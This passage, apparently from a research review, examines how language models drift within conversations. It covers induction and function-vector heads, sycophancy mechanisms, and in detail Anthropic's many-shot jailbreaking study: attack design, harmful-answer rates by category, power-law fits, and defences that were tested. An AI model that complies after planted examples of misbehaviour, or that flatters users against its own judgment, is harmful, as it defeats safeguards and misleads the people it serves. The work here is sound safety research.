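The result does not overturn the work of Olsson and colleagues, who instead measured how much prediction improves from early to late tokens. On that measure, Yin and Steinhardt found the opposite ranking in models with more than 345 million weights, although the difference shrank with size. Induction heads matter for text that repeats, such as the lists in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*. Function-vector heads matter for applying a demonstrated task to a new input, which looks closer to adopting a disposition.

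The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because they were selected for their effect on few-shot answers, while induction heads were selected for where they attend in random tokens. Using separate tasks for selection and testing reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it. The results also may not apply to assistants that drift despite post-training, because all 12 models tested are base models.

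Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, repeated the comparison on three newly trained models based on a 3-billion-weight design. One was a standard model, one was grown during training by duplicating its layers, and one ran a block of layers twice. In all three, removing function-vector heads did more harm to few-shot performance, while removing induction heads did more to reduce the improvement from early to late tokens. But the two models that reused layers depended more on induction heads for both than the standard model did, so the relative importance of the two kinds of head varies with how a model is built.

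Kapl and colleagues also measured the harm from removing heads at each position in texts of up to 4,096 tokens. The harm from removing function-vector heads levelled off early, while the harm from removing induction heads kept growing as the text went on. In the two models that reused layers, removing induction heads eventually did more harm. Copying may therefore matter more in long conversations than tests with ten short demonstrations suggest.

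### Heads that change their function during training

Many function-vector heads begin as induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt followed individual heads through eight snapshots of the seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at about step 16,000. Many heads that ended up with high function-vector scores had high induction scores early on, which then declined, and no head made the opposite change.

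They offer two conjectures. The first is that induction may be a stepping stone that makes the more complex function-vector mechanism easier to learn. This fits the timing, and few-shot accuracy also starts to rise when induction heads appear, well before function-vector heads do. However, some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. The second is that the heads that seem to change may actually perform induction and something else at once. If so, function-vector heads with no sign of induction should matter less, but removing them still does considerable damage.

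Minegishi and colleagues watched a model with two attention layers learn to go beyond copying. They trained it on three tasks, each of which attached different labels to the same 64 classes of item. The context held four items with their labels, followed by an item from a class not among them, so the model had to identify the task and recall the label from its weights. Its accuracy rose in three steps, each with its own circuit:

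1. At 30 to 40%, the circuit ignored the context. It used only what the model had memorised about the item, and with three possible tasks that gives the right label about a third of the time.
2. At about 75%, the circuit also took in the labels in the context, but not which items they belonged to. The labels alone can rule out some of the candidate answers.
3. At 100%, the circuit joined each item to its label and used the joined pairs to identify the task.

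Like the induction circuit, the third circuit starts with a record of the preceding token, but it uses that record to recognise a task rather than to find a match. A model could therefore plausibly build one mechanism from the other, although results from a two-layer model with artificial inputs can't establish that large language models do so.

The second circuit suggests a cruder form of drift. A model that used past verdicts without linking them to the stories they were about would pick up that reviews in this conversation are generous, but not what the praised stories were like. It might then review a much worse story generously too.

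### Strong signals and actual reliance

We cannot safely infer what a model is doing in a drifting conversation from its induction activity. Sabry and Belz (2025) show why in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*. They trained models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion weights, and gave some of them extra training in copying by mixing short repeated sequences of random tokens into ordinary text. All models of the same size received the same amount of computation.

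The practice reliably increased induction activity but did not reliably improve few-shot learning. Among models with a billion weights, the best one trained with the practice averaged 24.3 on standard benchmarks, while the one trained only on ordinary text averaged 24.2. On 19 simpler tasks similar to those of Todd and colleagues, the model trained without the practice did best.

Sabry and Belz then removed the top 2% of induction heads in each layer. This hurt in-context learning more than removing random heads did, and the relative drop was largest in the models trained only on ordinary text. The practised models had more induction activity but depended less on any particular head, apparently because they had spread induction over redundant heads. A strong induction signal during a conversation would therefore not show that the model's next reply depends on it.

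Two things may explain why removing induction heads did damage in these models, despite the results of Yin and Steinhardt's second round. The models had at most a billion weights, and induction heads may still matter for few-shot tasks at that size. Some of the removed heads may also have had function-vector properties.

### From tasks to dispositions

Function vectors partly explain how a model could go from copying words to drifting. If the assistant's past reviews yield a vector for "judge this story generously", the assistant could apply it to a story about a lighthouse and find new words of praise. A vector might also explain why the praise rises. In one of Hendel and colleagues' tasks, the model had to give the next letter of the alphabet, so a vector can represent a step beyond the input. A vector for "one step more generous than last time" is conceivable, but the model would have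 to compare its past verdicts with one another.

All of this goes well beyond the evidence. Hendel and colleagues studied only simple tasks with one-token answers, and most tasks in this literature are similar, with a clear right answer. Generosity, by contrast, is a matter of degree and affects a whole paragraph. A vector for generosity would resemble a persona direction, which is an internal vector for a character trait, and something other than demonstrations could activate such a vector.

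Compliance with requests a model would normally refuse is more complicated, because parts of the model resist it. In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that some attention heads in Llama-2-7B-Chat, an older open model, favour continuing and others favour refusing. A function vector for compliance would probably have to outweigh the heads that favour refusal, whereas a vector for capitals meets no such opposition.

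### The experiment that is still missing

No published study appears to have switched off induction heads or function-vector heads and then measured drift in a real conversation. The closest work concerns how a user's opinion changes a single answer.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, used factual questions that a model answers correctly until the user states a wrong opinion. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at around layer 12, the opinion began to affect the position where the answer would appear, but the model did not start retrieving its answer until layer 17. A small set of early heads carried the opinion. Ablating them removed most of the sycophantic agreement and only slightly reduced accuracy on questions asked without an opinion. In the Mistral and Gemma models they also tested, more heads carried the opinion.

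Chen and colleagues also tried a two-round conversation, in which the model answers correctly, the user proposes a wrong answer and the model switches to it. This time they restored each head's output to its value before the user objected, rather than ablating the head, and checked whether the correct answer came back. Eight of the ten most influential heads were the same as in the earlier experiment. When the user only expressed doubt, as in "Are you sure?", the overlap fell to four of ten, and some of the heads specific to this case seemed to suppress the model's original answer.

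These heads scored low on the standard tests for induction. More importantly, the assistant had not yet conceded anything when it switched, so it had no past concession to imitate. The experiments therefore show that user pressure acts through a mechanism separate from copying. Repeating the ablation in a long conversation would be informative. If the assistant still gave new stories inflated opening verdicts with the opinion heads switched off, the user's pressure at that moment could hardly be the whole explanation.

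*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) found that the heads most closely linked to sycophancy in Gemma 3 attended mainly to the later part of the dialogue. This is more consistent with a response to the latest objection than with the combined effect of many past concessions. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) found sycophancy to be so widely distributed that the ten most influential heads together accounted for only 1.6 to 4.4% of a full layer's effect. Removing a handful of heads in such an experiment might therefore change little, even if attention heads were responsible.

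*Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) also provides some evidence of imitation in long interactions. It studied models that act over many steps, for example to find a way through a maze. While writing a reply, the models attended strongly to the corresponding positions in their own earlier replies. At the tenth token, for instance, they attended to the region around the tenth token of each earlier reply. Attention to past replies also grew as the history lengthened, while attention to the user's messages stayed fairly stable. This looks more like copying than the effect of a function vector. But Wan and colleagues averaged attention over all heads, so their measurements don't show which heads were responsible or whether the behaviour depended on them.

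Even ablating all the function-vector heads could give a misleading result. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) found that some candidate function-vector heads in small Pythia models support the answer that the demonstrations call for, while others suppress it. Removing the suppressing heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. In one case, removing either group alone clearly shifted the model's average preference for the correct answer, but removing both left it almost unchanged because their effects nearly cancelled out. If the same holds for flattery, an experimenter who removed all the function-vector heads and saw no change in drift could wrongly conclude that the heads had nothing to do with it.

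## Many-shot jailbreaking: what happens as the examples multiply

Researchers can also vary the number of examples in the context, without altering the model, and measure how its answers change. The central experiment of this kind is Anthropic's 2024 study of many-shot jailbreaking. It mainly tested Claude 2.0, which is now several generations old, so the percentages don't carry over to current models. The controls and the shape of the curves are more relevant today.

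The study grew out of the expansion of context windows during 2023, when the longest went from roughly the length of an essay to that of several novels. This left room for hundreds of examples instead of a handful. Anthropic mentions Sydney, the model behind Microsoft's Bing Chat, among the risks of long contexts. Sydney is a famous case of drift because its behaviour changed in long conversations. But the study did not examine real conversations, since the experimenters planted every example.

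### The design and the two measures

Each test context held a number of invented exchanges in which an assistant misbehaved, followed by a new request. The experimenters then looked at how the tested model responded to that last request. They used three kinds of test:

- harmful requests in four categories (violent or hateful content, deception, discrimination, and illegal or regulated goods)
- yes-or-no questions about malign personality traits, such as psychopathy
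- harmless questions, which the assistant in the examples answered with insults

"Many-shot Jailbreaking" measured the share of harmful answers using the same final requests at every context length, so longer contexts differed from shorter ones only in the number of examples before the request. Claude 2.0 itself classified each answer to a harmful request as either a refusal or harmful, and its labels matched human labels about 98% of the time in a check of 2,000 answers.

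The second measure is negative log-likelihood, or NLL. The experimenters take a harmful answer that already exists and calculate how unlikely the model finds it:

NLL = −log P(answer | examples, request)

A lower NLL means a more likely answer, and NLL picks up changes that counting harmful answers misses. Suppose the probability of a one-word harmful answer rises from 0.01% to 0.1%. Someone who samples 256 answers will most likely see no harmful ones in either case, but the NLL has fallen from 9.2 to 6.9. NLL also takes little compute to measure. The model predicts each answer in the context from the preceding text alone, so a single run over a context with 100 examples gives 100 measurements, each with one more example than the last.

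### From one example to 205

The table gives the percentage of harmful answers from Claude 2.0 in each category of harmful request.

| Number of examples | 1 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 205 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.39 | 1.17 | 5.86 | 18.36 | 36.72 | 51.17 | 72.66 |
| Discrimination | 0.78 | 0.78 | 1.95 | 8.20 | 33.20 | 64.45 | 67.58 |
| Illegal or regulated goods | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 11.72 | 31.25 | 39.84 | 57.42 |
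| Violent or hateful | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 3.91 | 13.67 | 28.91 | 39.06 |

The safety training almost always worked with only a handful of examples. For deception, it began to fail at around 16 examples and failed in about half of cases at 128. The failure rate was still rising at the longest contexts, nearly 70,000 tokens.

Anthropic gave no error bars. Every percentage in the table is a multiple of 1/256, which suggests 256 answers per cell. If so, 0.39% is one harmful answer, and most of the variation in the columns for 1 and 8 examples is noise. The margin of error on the 72.66% would be five or six percentage points, so the overall rise is far too large to be chance.

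The number of examples needed depended heavily on the behaviour. Claude 2.0 insulted the user in over half of its answers after about 8 examples, and in over 90% after 256. It produced violent or hateful content in only 39% of its answers after 205 examples. The model may have produced insults more readily because the questions were harmless and would not have triggered a refusal on their own.

This variation matters for drift because few conversations contain a hundred concessions. If the number of examples needed to produce a behaviour depends on how strongly post-training opposes it, a few concessions might be enough to make a model give a slightly generous story review.

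On the personality questions, about 128 examples were enough to make all five models tested (Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B) display the trait in nearly all of their answers. The models came from four developers, so the effect doesn't seem to be a quirk of one company's training. Still, one-word answers to a questionnaire are weak evidence of how a model would act.

A separate part of the team repeated the main experiment with its own code and 200 requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful behaviours. With 128 examples, Claude 2.0 complied with 31% of the requests, well below most of the rates in the table for that number of examples, but the requests and the grading were different. The rate again rose with the number of examples.

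### The power law

Anthropic found that the average NLL of a harmful answer follows a simple formula, where *n* is the number of examples:

NLL(n) = C · n^(−α) + K

- C sets the starting level. At one example, n^(−α) equals 1, so the NLL is C + K. A higher C means more resistance to begin with.
- α, the exponent, is the speed of learning from the context. At α = 0, examples would have no effect. The larger α is, the faster each added example wears down the resistance.
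- K is the floor that the NLL approaches as examples multiply without limit. If K were 1, no number of examples could push the probability of a one-word answer above 37%.

Some invented numbers show how the formula behaves. Take a one-word answer with C = 8, α = 0.5 and K = 0:

| Examples | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Probability | 0.03% | 1.8% | 14% | 37% | 61% |

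Each fourfold increase in the number of examples halves the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the harmful answer. The NLL drops most between 1 and 4 examples, when the harmful answer is still rare.

On logarithmic axes, the formula gives a straight line when K is zero. The line's height at one example is the intercept, and its steepness is the exponent. A positive K makes the line level off. The formula gives an infinite NLL at zero examples, so in an appendix the study tests a version that replaces *n* with 1 + n/n_c, where n_c is another fitted constant. This version describes short contexts better, although the experimenters concede that the extra constant may be the reason.

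NLL is harder to interpret for long answers because it adds up the improbability of every token. On the harmful requests, Claude 2.0's values ranged from 400 to 560. At those values, the model would practically never write the exact answer being scored, even if it gave *some* harmful answer most of the time. So NLL can be used to track change on long answers, but it can't be converted into a rate of compliance.

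NLL also conflates a model's willingness to give an answer with its familiarity with the answer's style. The example answers and the scored answer came from the same source, so they probably resemble each other in tone, length and layout. A model that has read thirty examples will predict the wording of the next answer better, even if it would never have written that answer itself. Some of the measured decline in NLL may therefore come from learning the style. The percentages in the first table don't have this problem.

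### Which changes affect the slope

The NLL of the target answers also fell along power laws on six harmless datasets, which covered logic, common misconceptions, ambiguous pronouns, trivia, common sense and fact-checking. This is the main evidence for the prediction that harmful and harmless behaviours follow similar curves. The comparison isn't exact, because the harmless curves come from the base model underlying Claude 2.0 and the harmful ones come from the finished assistant.

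The four categories of harmful requests had similar exponents, despite their very different content. This suggests that they differ mainly in how much resistance the model starts with, and less in how fast examples reduce it.

The experimenters also varied the labels that mark who is speaking in the invented dialogue, for instance by translating them. This moved the intercept but barely changed the slope. To see why, they found the direction in the model's residual stream that separates the user's label from the assistant's, then replaced both labels with unrelated words. Over the first few exchanges, the internal representations of these words came to line up with the correct roles. This happened even when the conversation began with the assistant, which made the words initially point the wrong way. The model had inferred from context which speaker was the assistant. Examples therefore don't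 need to exactly match the format of the assistant's own turns to influence the model.

### Examples on a different topic

One test varied the subject of the examples while keeping every final request about deception. Claude 2.0 gave roughly as many harmful answers when the examples came from a mixture of the other categories as when they were about deception too. Examples from the discrimination category alone had hardly any effect.

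In the other categories, mixed examples from other topics were usually less effective than examples on the same topic, but their effect still grew steadily as their number increased.

A natural reading is that the model continues whatever the examples have in common. If they are all discriminatory, they fit the narrow pattern "this assistant makes discriminatory statements", which implies nothing about deception. If they cover many subjects, the pattern that fits best is "this assistant answers everything". On this reading, an assistant that has overpraised only a user's short stories might still review the same user's business plan candidly, but one that has given in to the user on stories, facts and plans might give in on anything.

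The discrimination-only condition is also a partial control for length. Its contexts contained just as many examples and just as much misbehaviour, but they didn't break down refusals on every topic, so a long context full of harmful text is not enough to do that. The control is only partial because a fair test of length would fill the context with harmless exchanges and then make a harmful request. That test matters because length alone may weaken refusals somewhat.

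### Larger models learn faster, at least on some tasks

Anthropic ran the same tests on five models of different sizes from the Claude 2.0 family. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given probability of misbehaving, and their exponents were larger. We would expect this if many-shot jailbreaking is a form of in-context learning, since larger models tend to be better at learning from examples. It is also a safety concern, because the most capable models would be the easiest to jailbreak this way.

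The study's own appendix complicates this. There the experimenters fitted one formula to both the number of examples *n* and the number of weights *N*:

NLL(n, N) = Cₙ · (1 + n/n_c)^(−αₙ) + C_N · (1 + N/N_c)^(−α_N)

The first term depends only on the examples, and the second only on model size. The exponent αₙ is therefore the same for every model, and a larger model just has a lower floor. This fits two harmless datasets well: TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The models came from an older family and had up to 52 billion weights.

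Part of the conflict could be an artefact of how the curves are drawn. A high floor makes a line look flatter on logarithmic axes. With C = 10 and α = 0.5, going from 1 to 64 examples divides the NLL by 8 if the floor is zero, but only by 2.4 if the floor is 5. Two models with the same exponent but different floors would seem to learn at different speeds.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because the combined formula does not fit the psychopathy test. Size may really affect how fast models learn some behaviours but not others. In that case the harmful and harmless curves would have the same general form but respond differently to size, which would weaken the argument that they have the same cause.

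### What safety training changes

The correlations so far don't show how post-training affects the curve. Anthropic tested this by changing the training and measuring the curve again. Of the study's experiments, these come closest to a causal test of the third link in the drift hypothesis, the contest between evidence and post-training.

The experimenters first measured how the curve changed during ordinary post-training. This had two stages: supervised learning, in which the model imitates good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which it produces its own answers and training reinforces the better ones. Both stages raised the NLL of harmful answers at the start of the curve, so the model resisted more when it had seen few examples. But the exponent did not go down, so each further example reduced that resistance about as fast as before.

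Reinforcement learning can also change how sharply a model concentrates its probability on the most likely tokens, which would alter every NLL without making the model safer. The experimenters tested for this by varying the temperature, which controls this sharpness. The effect on NLL was small compared with the rise during training.

Reducing the exponent α is a much more robust defence than raising the starting point C, as the invented numbers from earlier show. If training doubles C from 8 to 16 and leaves α at 0.5, the model needs 256 examples instead of 64 to reach an NLL of 1. That could be a good defence if the context window can't hold 256 examples. If training instead leaves C at 8 and reduces α to 0.1, the model needs about a billion examples.

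The experimenters then showed the model contexts with up to ten examples, some harmful and some benign, and trained it to always give a benign final answer. They tested it on contexts with up to 30 examples. The NLL of harmful answers rose again at the start of the curve, and again the exponent hardly changed. Reinforcement learning with many-shot contexts in the training mix gave the same result. Anthropic wrote that this kind of fine-tuning "merely delayed the jailbreak".

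For benign answers, the supervised training reduced the slope to zero. The model had learned these answers so thoroughly that benign examples in the context no longer made them more likely. Training can therefore eliminate learning from context for a behaviour the model has already fully adopted, but in these experiments it did not do so for a behaviour the model was supposed to avoid.

If this is right, post-training sets the odds at the start of a conversation but has little influence on how fast the conversation changes them, which fits the drift hypothesis well. However, the training experiments measured only NLL, and the unchanged exponent could partly reflect learning of style. Training a model to decline harmful requests wouldn't necessarily stop it from picking up the style of harmful answers. Counting harmful answers before and after training would have settled whether the exponent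 reflects more than style.

### Fine-tuning that did flatten the curve

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, did count them and came to a different conclusion. Nina Panickssery had also worked on Anthropic's study. The two researchers reproduced the power law on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, then fine-tuned it on about 4,000 examples. These included many-shot contexts that end with the model breaking the pattern and behaving properly, ordinary conversations, and a few number puzzles to preserve in-context learning.

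This time the slope changed. On two of three sets of harmful requests and on the insult test, the NLL no longer fell as examples were added, and on the remaining set it fell more slowly than before. At the longest contexts tested, two other language models used as judges rated 21 to 46% of the original model's answers to harmful requests as inappropriate, and about 96% of its answers on the insult test. After fine-tuning, the share of inappropriate answers was at most 4% on each of the four tests.

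Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference to their training data. Chat models rely on special markers to tell the user's text from the assistant's. Half of the many-shot training contexts included imitations of these markers within the user's message. The researchers report that without these imitations, the model did not generalise beyond its training set.

The range of the tests may matter as much. Anthropic trained on up to ten examples and tested on up to 30, so its models had to extrapolate. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on contexts with 8 to 65 examples and tested on up to 48. Their set-up allowed only 8,192 tokens of context, so they didn't measure what happens beyond the lengths seen in training. On the one dataset where a downward slope remained, they projected that the model would begin to fail at around 256 examples, which looks more like the delay Anthropic found than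 like immunity.

The fine-tuned model could still learn harmless patterns, such as labeling ones and zeros as odd or even, from examples alone, and did so as well as the original model. Anthropic had warned that if harmful and harmless learning use the same circuits, it may be hard to block one without damaging the other. Ackerman and Panickssery blocked harmful learning while preserving harmless learning in this model, on one simple task. The two kinds of learning might still share circuits, with training adding a check on which patterns the model continues.

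In long, ordinary conversations, however, the judges preferred the original model's replies to the fine-tuned model's by more than two to one, though they didn't consider the fine-tuned model's replies inappropriate. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that more varied training conversations would fix this.

### A warning works better than counterexamples

Anthropic also tried two defences that add text to the context without changing the model's weights. The tests used 256 harmful questions from all four categories. With 205 harmful examples and no defence, Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers 61% of the time.

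The first defence put 20 demonstrations of the model refusing harmful questions before the harmful examples, which reduced the rate only to 54%. The second added a short warning before and after the context, telling the model that the question might be an attempt to trick it and that it was free to refuse. This reduced the rate to 2%.

The weak effect of the refusals is roughly what one would expect if the model weighs up examples, since there were only 20 refusals to 205 harmful answers. The warning is harder to explain this way, because a few sentences of instruction outweighed hundreds of demonstrations. An instruction therefore can't simply count as one more example, which agrees with the evidence that models process instructions and demonstrations through partly different attention heads. The warning may have led the model to treat the examples as an attempt at manipulation rather than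 a record of its own behaviour.

Position could also explain some of the difference. The refusals came at the beginning, far from the final question, while part of the warning came right after that question. The study did not test refusals at the end or a warning only at the start. It also did not measure how often the warning made the model refuse harmless questions.

The result suggests a simple test of whether accumulated examples cause drift. An experimenter could take a conversation in which an assistant has begun to flatter the user's stories and add a brief reminder to judge the next one on its merits. If the examples are the cause, the reminder might work far better than a few candid reviews inserted among the generous ones. That outcome would not prove the examples are the cause, though, since a reminder could also counteract a tendency to please that didn't come from them.

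### Where things stand in 2026

Leading models now differ greatly in their resistance to jailbreaks in general. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A jailbreak counts as universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. This count can't show how a model's answers change as examples accumulate, so a model with no known universal jailbreak could still have the same exponent as Claude 2.0, with a much higher starting point.

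A deployed product's resistance may not come from the model itself. When Anthropic published its findings in 2024, it had already added defences to its own systems, and it reported more success with classifying and modifying the input before it reaches the model than with fine-tuning. Such a filter could block hundreds of planted harmful exchanges but still not prevent a user from gradually talking an assistant into flattery.

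The most recent results broken down by number of examples come from older open models. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested three of them on 400 HarmBench requests with up to 256 examples. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how willing and specific it was and kept the worst of three attempts, so a score of 0.4 does not mean that 40% of the answers were harmful.

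| Examples | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.080 | 0.078 | 0.103 |
| 1 | 0.085 | 0.136 | 0.145 |
| 8 | 0.136 | 0.153 | 0.150 |
| 32 | 0.303 | 0.176 | 0.158 |
| 64 | 0.429 | 0.212 | 0.166 |
| 128 | 0.458 | 0.259 | 0.186 |
| 256 | 0.425 | 0.286 | 0.240 |

More examples still produce more harmful answers, but the pattern of increase differs between models. Llama's score rose steeply between 8 and 64 examples and then levelled off, whereas Claude 2.0's rate of harmful answers had kept climbing. The larger Qwen model's score changed less than the smaller one's, contrary to the trend in the Claude 2.0 family, but two models are too few to refute that trend. The scores also can't be compared directly with Anthropic's percentages, partly because Orgad and colleagues based their version of the method on one that other researchers had tuned on this benchmark.

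In their main ablation experiment, they set to zero the individual weights that contributed most to harmful answers but mattered little for ordinary tasks. These made up no more than about 0.001% of each model. In both Qwen models, the curve became almost flat, with scores of 0.021 and 0.013 at 256 examples.

Llama behaved differently. Without these weights, its score stayed below 0.005 with up to four examples, then rose to 0.078 at eight and 0.245 at 16, slightly above the intact model's 0.218. At 256 examples, removing the weights reduced the score by only 44%, compared with 88 to 99% in the other supplementary tests on the same model. Perhaps a long series of examples lets the model produce harmful answers by a route that depends less on the missing weights. If so, removing the parts of a model that produce a behaviour at the start of a conversation may not prevent it from picking the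 behaviour up again later.

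## Why evidence builds slowly and behaviour can change suddenly

The many-shot experiments show how a model's answers change as examples accumulate, but not why the curves have the shape they do. Researchers have tried to derive that shape from the workings of a single attention head, from Bayes' theorem and from an analogy with training.

### A head that averages its examples

An appendix to Anthropic's many-shot study presents a toy model that simplifies the function-vector account. Early layers still summarise each demonstration at its last token, but a single attention head attends equally to all these tokens and writes their average. This average is the only information about the demonstrations that later layers receive.

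Let vᵢ be what the head would write if it attended only to demonstration *i*. With *n* demonstrations, it writes

hₙ = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

A handful of demonstrations is an imperfect sample, so hₙ misses v, the average over all possible demonstrations, by an amount that shrinks with √n. Let f(h) be the probability of a harmful answer when the head writes h. Close to v, a miss in one direction raises f about as much as the opposite miss lowers it, so these effects cancel on average. What remains comes from the bend in f and is proportional to the square of the miss, which on average is a constant divided by *n*:

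average of f(hₙ) ≈ f(v) + constant / n

If the probability is 4 percentage points below its limit with 4 examples, it will be 1 point below with 16 and a quarter of a point below with 64. Here noise holds the probability below its limit. If the limit is below 50%, noise instead raises the average probability, because an S-shaped curve bends upwards in that range. Adding examples then lowers the average.

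The appendix gives a second reason why the approach to the limit follows 1/n. Softmax always leaves some attention on the token that marks the start of the text. If this token weighs as much as *s* demonstrations, *n* demonstrations together receive n / (n + s) of the attention. With s = 20, they receive 20% at n = 5, 50% at n = 20 and 90% at n = 180. The start token keeps the rest, which is close to s/n once *n* is large. This version resembles drift more closely, because the model begins from a default that the demonstrations gradually dilute.

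Continuing a repeated token, as in "a a a a", is a special case of the toy model in which each "a" counts as a demonstration. The previous-token head summarises the demonstrations, and the induction head averages over them because they all match equally well. The demonstrations are identical, so there is no noise to average away, and only the start token slows the approach to the limit.

### What the shape of a curve can show

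The toy model predicts that α equals 1 in the formula for negative log-likelihood, NLL(n) = C · n^(−α) + K. This follows if the limiting probability is above zero, because the NLL then approaches its limit at the same rate as the probability does.

Anthropic's measurements look very different at first. On the harmful requests, the NLL stayed between 400 and 560 from 1 to 64 examples, so the average slope on logarithmic axes was at most about 0.08. But a high floor, K, flattens the line, and K must be well above zero here because a model can never be certain of the exact wording of a long answer.

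The start token can also make the exponent look too small. Over a short range, the start token's share of the attention falls like a power law whose exponent equals the demonstrations' share. With s = 20, this exponent is 0.2 around 5 examples and 0.9 around 180, so a shallow slope at the start doesn't refute the toy model. Anthropic's finding that larger models have larger exponents is harder to reconcile with the toy model, unless the floor or the start token's weight also changes with size.

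*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) argues that the toy model must be missing the real mechanism, because curves that level off at both ends fit real models better, and the toy model's power law levels off only as the number of examples grows. This is a fair objection to the averaging-noise version of the toy model but not to the start-token version. With no examples, the head writes only the start token's content, so the start-token version levels off at both ends. The start token's share, s / (n + s), equals 1 / (1 + n/s), which is Anthropic's own bounded power law with an exponent of 1.

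Anthropic found that harmless tasks also follow power laws, and took this as some evidence that many-shot jailbreaking and ordinary in-context learning have related mechanisms. The toy model weakens this inference because it shows that different causes, averaging noise and attention to the start token, can produce the same 1/n curve.

Averaging over many requests can also create a power law that no single request follows. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves a result of this kind for repeated attempts at problems. Each problem's chance of remaining unsolved falls exponentially, but the average over all problems can follow a power law if enough of them are very hard. The same could happen with examples in a context. Suppose resistance to each request fades as e^(−rn), with the rate *r* spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average is then

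(1 − e^(−n)) / n

which is almost exactly 1/n after a few examples. Anthropic's curves are averages over many requests, so their shape says little about what happens inside the model on any one of them. A shared power law is compatible with a shared mechanism but is weak evidence for it. Disabling a component and checking whether harmful and harmless learning both suffer would be a much better test.

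### Examples as evidence

The Bayesian account treats the examples as evidence about what kind of text the model is continuing, without specifying a circuit. The most developed form of this account is in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, by Eric Bigelow and colleagues (March 2026 version).

Take two hypotheses about the assistant in the story example. Under *c*, it overpraises stories, and under *c′*, it reviews them candidly. By Bayes' theorem, the odds after a context *x* are

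p(c | x) / p(c′ | x) = [p(c) / p(c′)] × [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)]

The first factor on the right is the odds before any examples. The second is how much better *c* predicts the context than *c′* does. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log-odds = prior log-odds + evidence

The prior log-odds measure how strongly the model leans towards or against a behaviour before it has seen any examples. The corresponding probability is p = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)), so log-odds of 0 mean 50%, −3 means about 5% and +3 about 95%.

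To measure the evidence, Bigelow and colleagues assume that a hypothesis loses a fixed amount of log-likelihood for each reply in the context that contradicts it. If all N replies fit *c*, then *c* loses nothing and *c′* loses an amount proportional to N. The evidence for *c* over *c′* would then grow linearly with N, so the hundredth example would count as much as the first.

Studies of in-context learning have found slower growth, so they add a discount. It comes from *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), which used it to describe how neural networks learn during *training*. Suppose the NLL of the n-th example exceeds its floor by A/n^α, as in a power law. Over N examples, the excess adds up to

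A/1^α + A/2^α + … + A/N^α ≈ γN^(1−α), where γ = A / (1 − α)

This discounted total replaces N as the amount of evidence, an approximation that requires α to be below 1. The discount is an assumption that makes the theory match observed curves, and it doesn't follow from Bayes' theorem. It may reflect partial redundancy in later examples, since someone who has read nine inflated reviews learns little from a tenth.

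The final formula has one more term:

log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Here *b* is the prior log-odds, and *m* is the strength of a direct push on the model's activations. The experimenters compute the difference between the model's average activations on two contrasting sets of prompts, then add a multiple of this vector to the residual stream. They assume that the log-odds depend linearly on how far the residual stream points in this direction, so a push adds a fixed amount, a·m, whatever the conversation contains. (The paper switches between two sign conventions for the S-shaped function. In the convention used here, examples of a behaviour raise its probability.)

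### The crossover point

Suppose there is no push, γ = 1 and 1 − α = 0.5, so the evidence is √N. The table gives the probability of the demonstrated behaviour for two invented priors.

| Examples | 0 | 9 | 16 | 36 | 64 | 81 | 144 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 0 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 12 |
| Probability, b = −6 | 0.25% | 5% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 95% | 99.8% |
| Probability, b = −9 | 0.01% | 0.25% | 0.7% | 5% | 27% | 50% | 95% |

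With b = −6, the first 9 examples add 3 units of evidence, but the probability is still only 5%, so an observer would hardly notice a change. The next 27 examples also add 3 units, and these raise the probability to 50%. Each new example adds less evidence than the one before, but the behaviour changes most when the probability is near 50%, because a given amount of evidence moves the probability furthest there.

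The change in this example is only relatively sudden, since the probability rises from 10% after about 14 examples to 90% after about 67. It looks much more abrupt on the logarithmic axes that researchers often use. The answer itself can change abruptly if the software always picks the most likely option, because a yes-or-no answer then flips when the probability passes 50%, even if it has only risen from 49% to 51%.

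The crossover point N\* is the number of shots at which the demonstrated behaviour becomes more likely than the default one. Setting the log-odds to zero gives

N\* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

With an exponent of 0.5, the number of examples at the crossover is the square of the prior's distance from zero, divided by γ². Moving the prior from −6 to −9 raises the crossover from 36 examples to 81. A push of 3 units in favour of the behaviour would lower it from 36 to 9.

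The formula may explain Anthropic's finding that safety training raised the starting point of the curve but left the exponent unchanged. Such training would change *b*, which delays the crossover without preventing it. A stronger prior also makes the change sharper relative to the number of examples that precede it. With *b* = −9, reaching 90% takes 2.7 times as many examples as reaching 10%, compared with 4.6 times as many with *b* = −6. A model that has resisted for longer could therefore give proportionally less warning before it changes.

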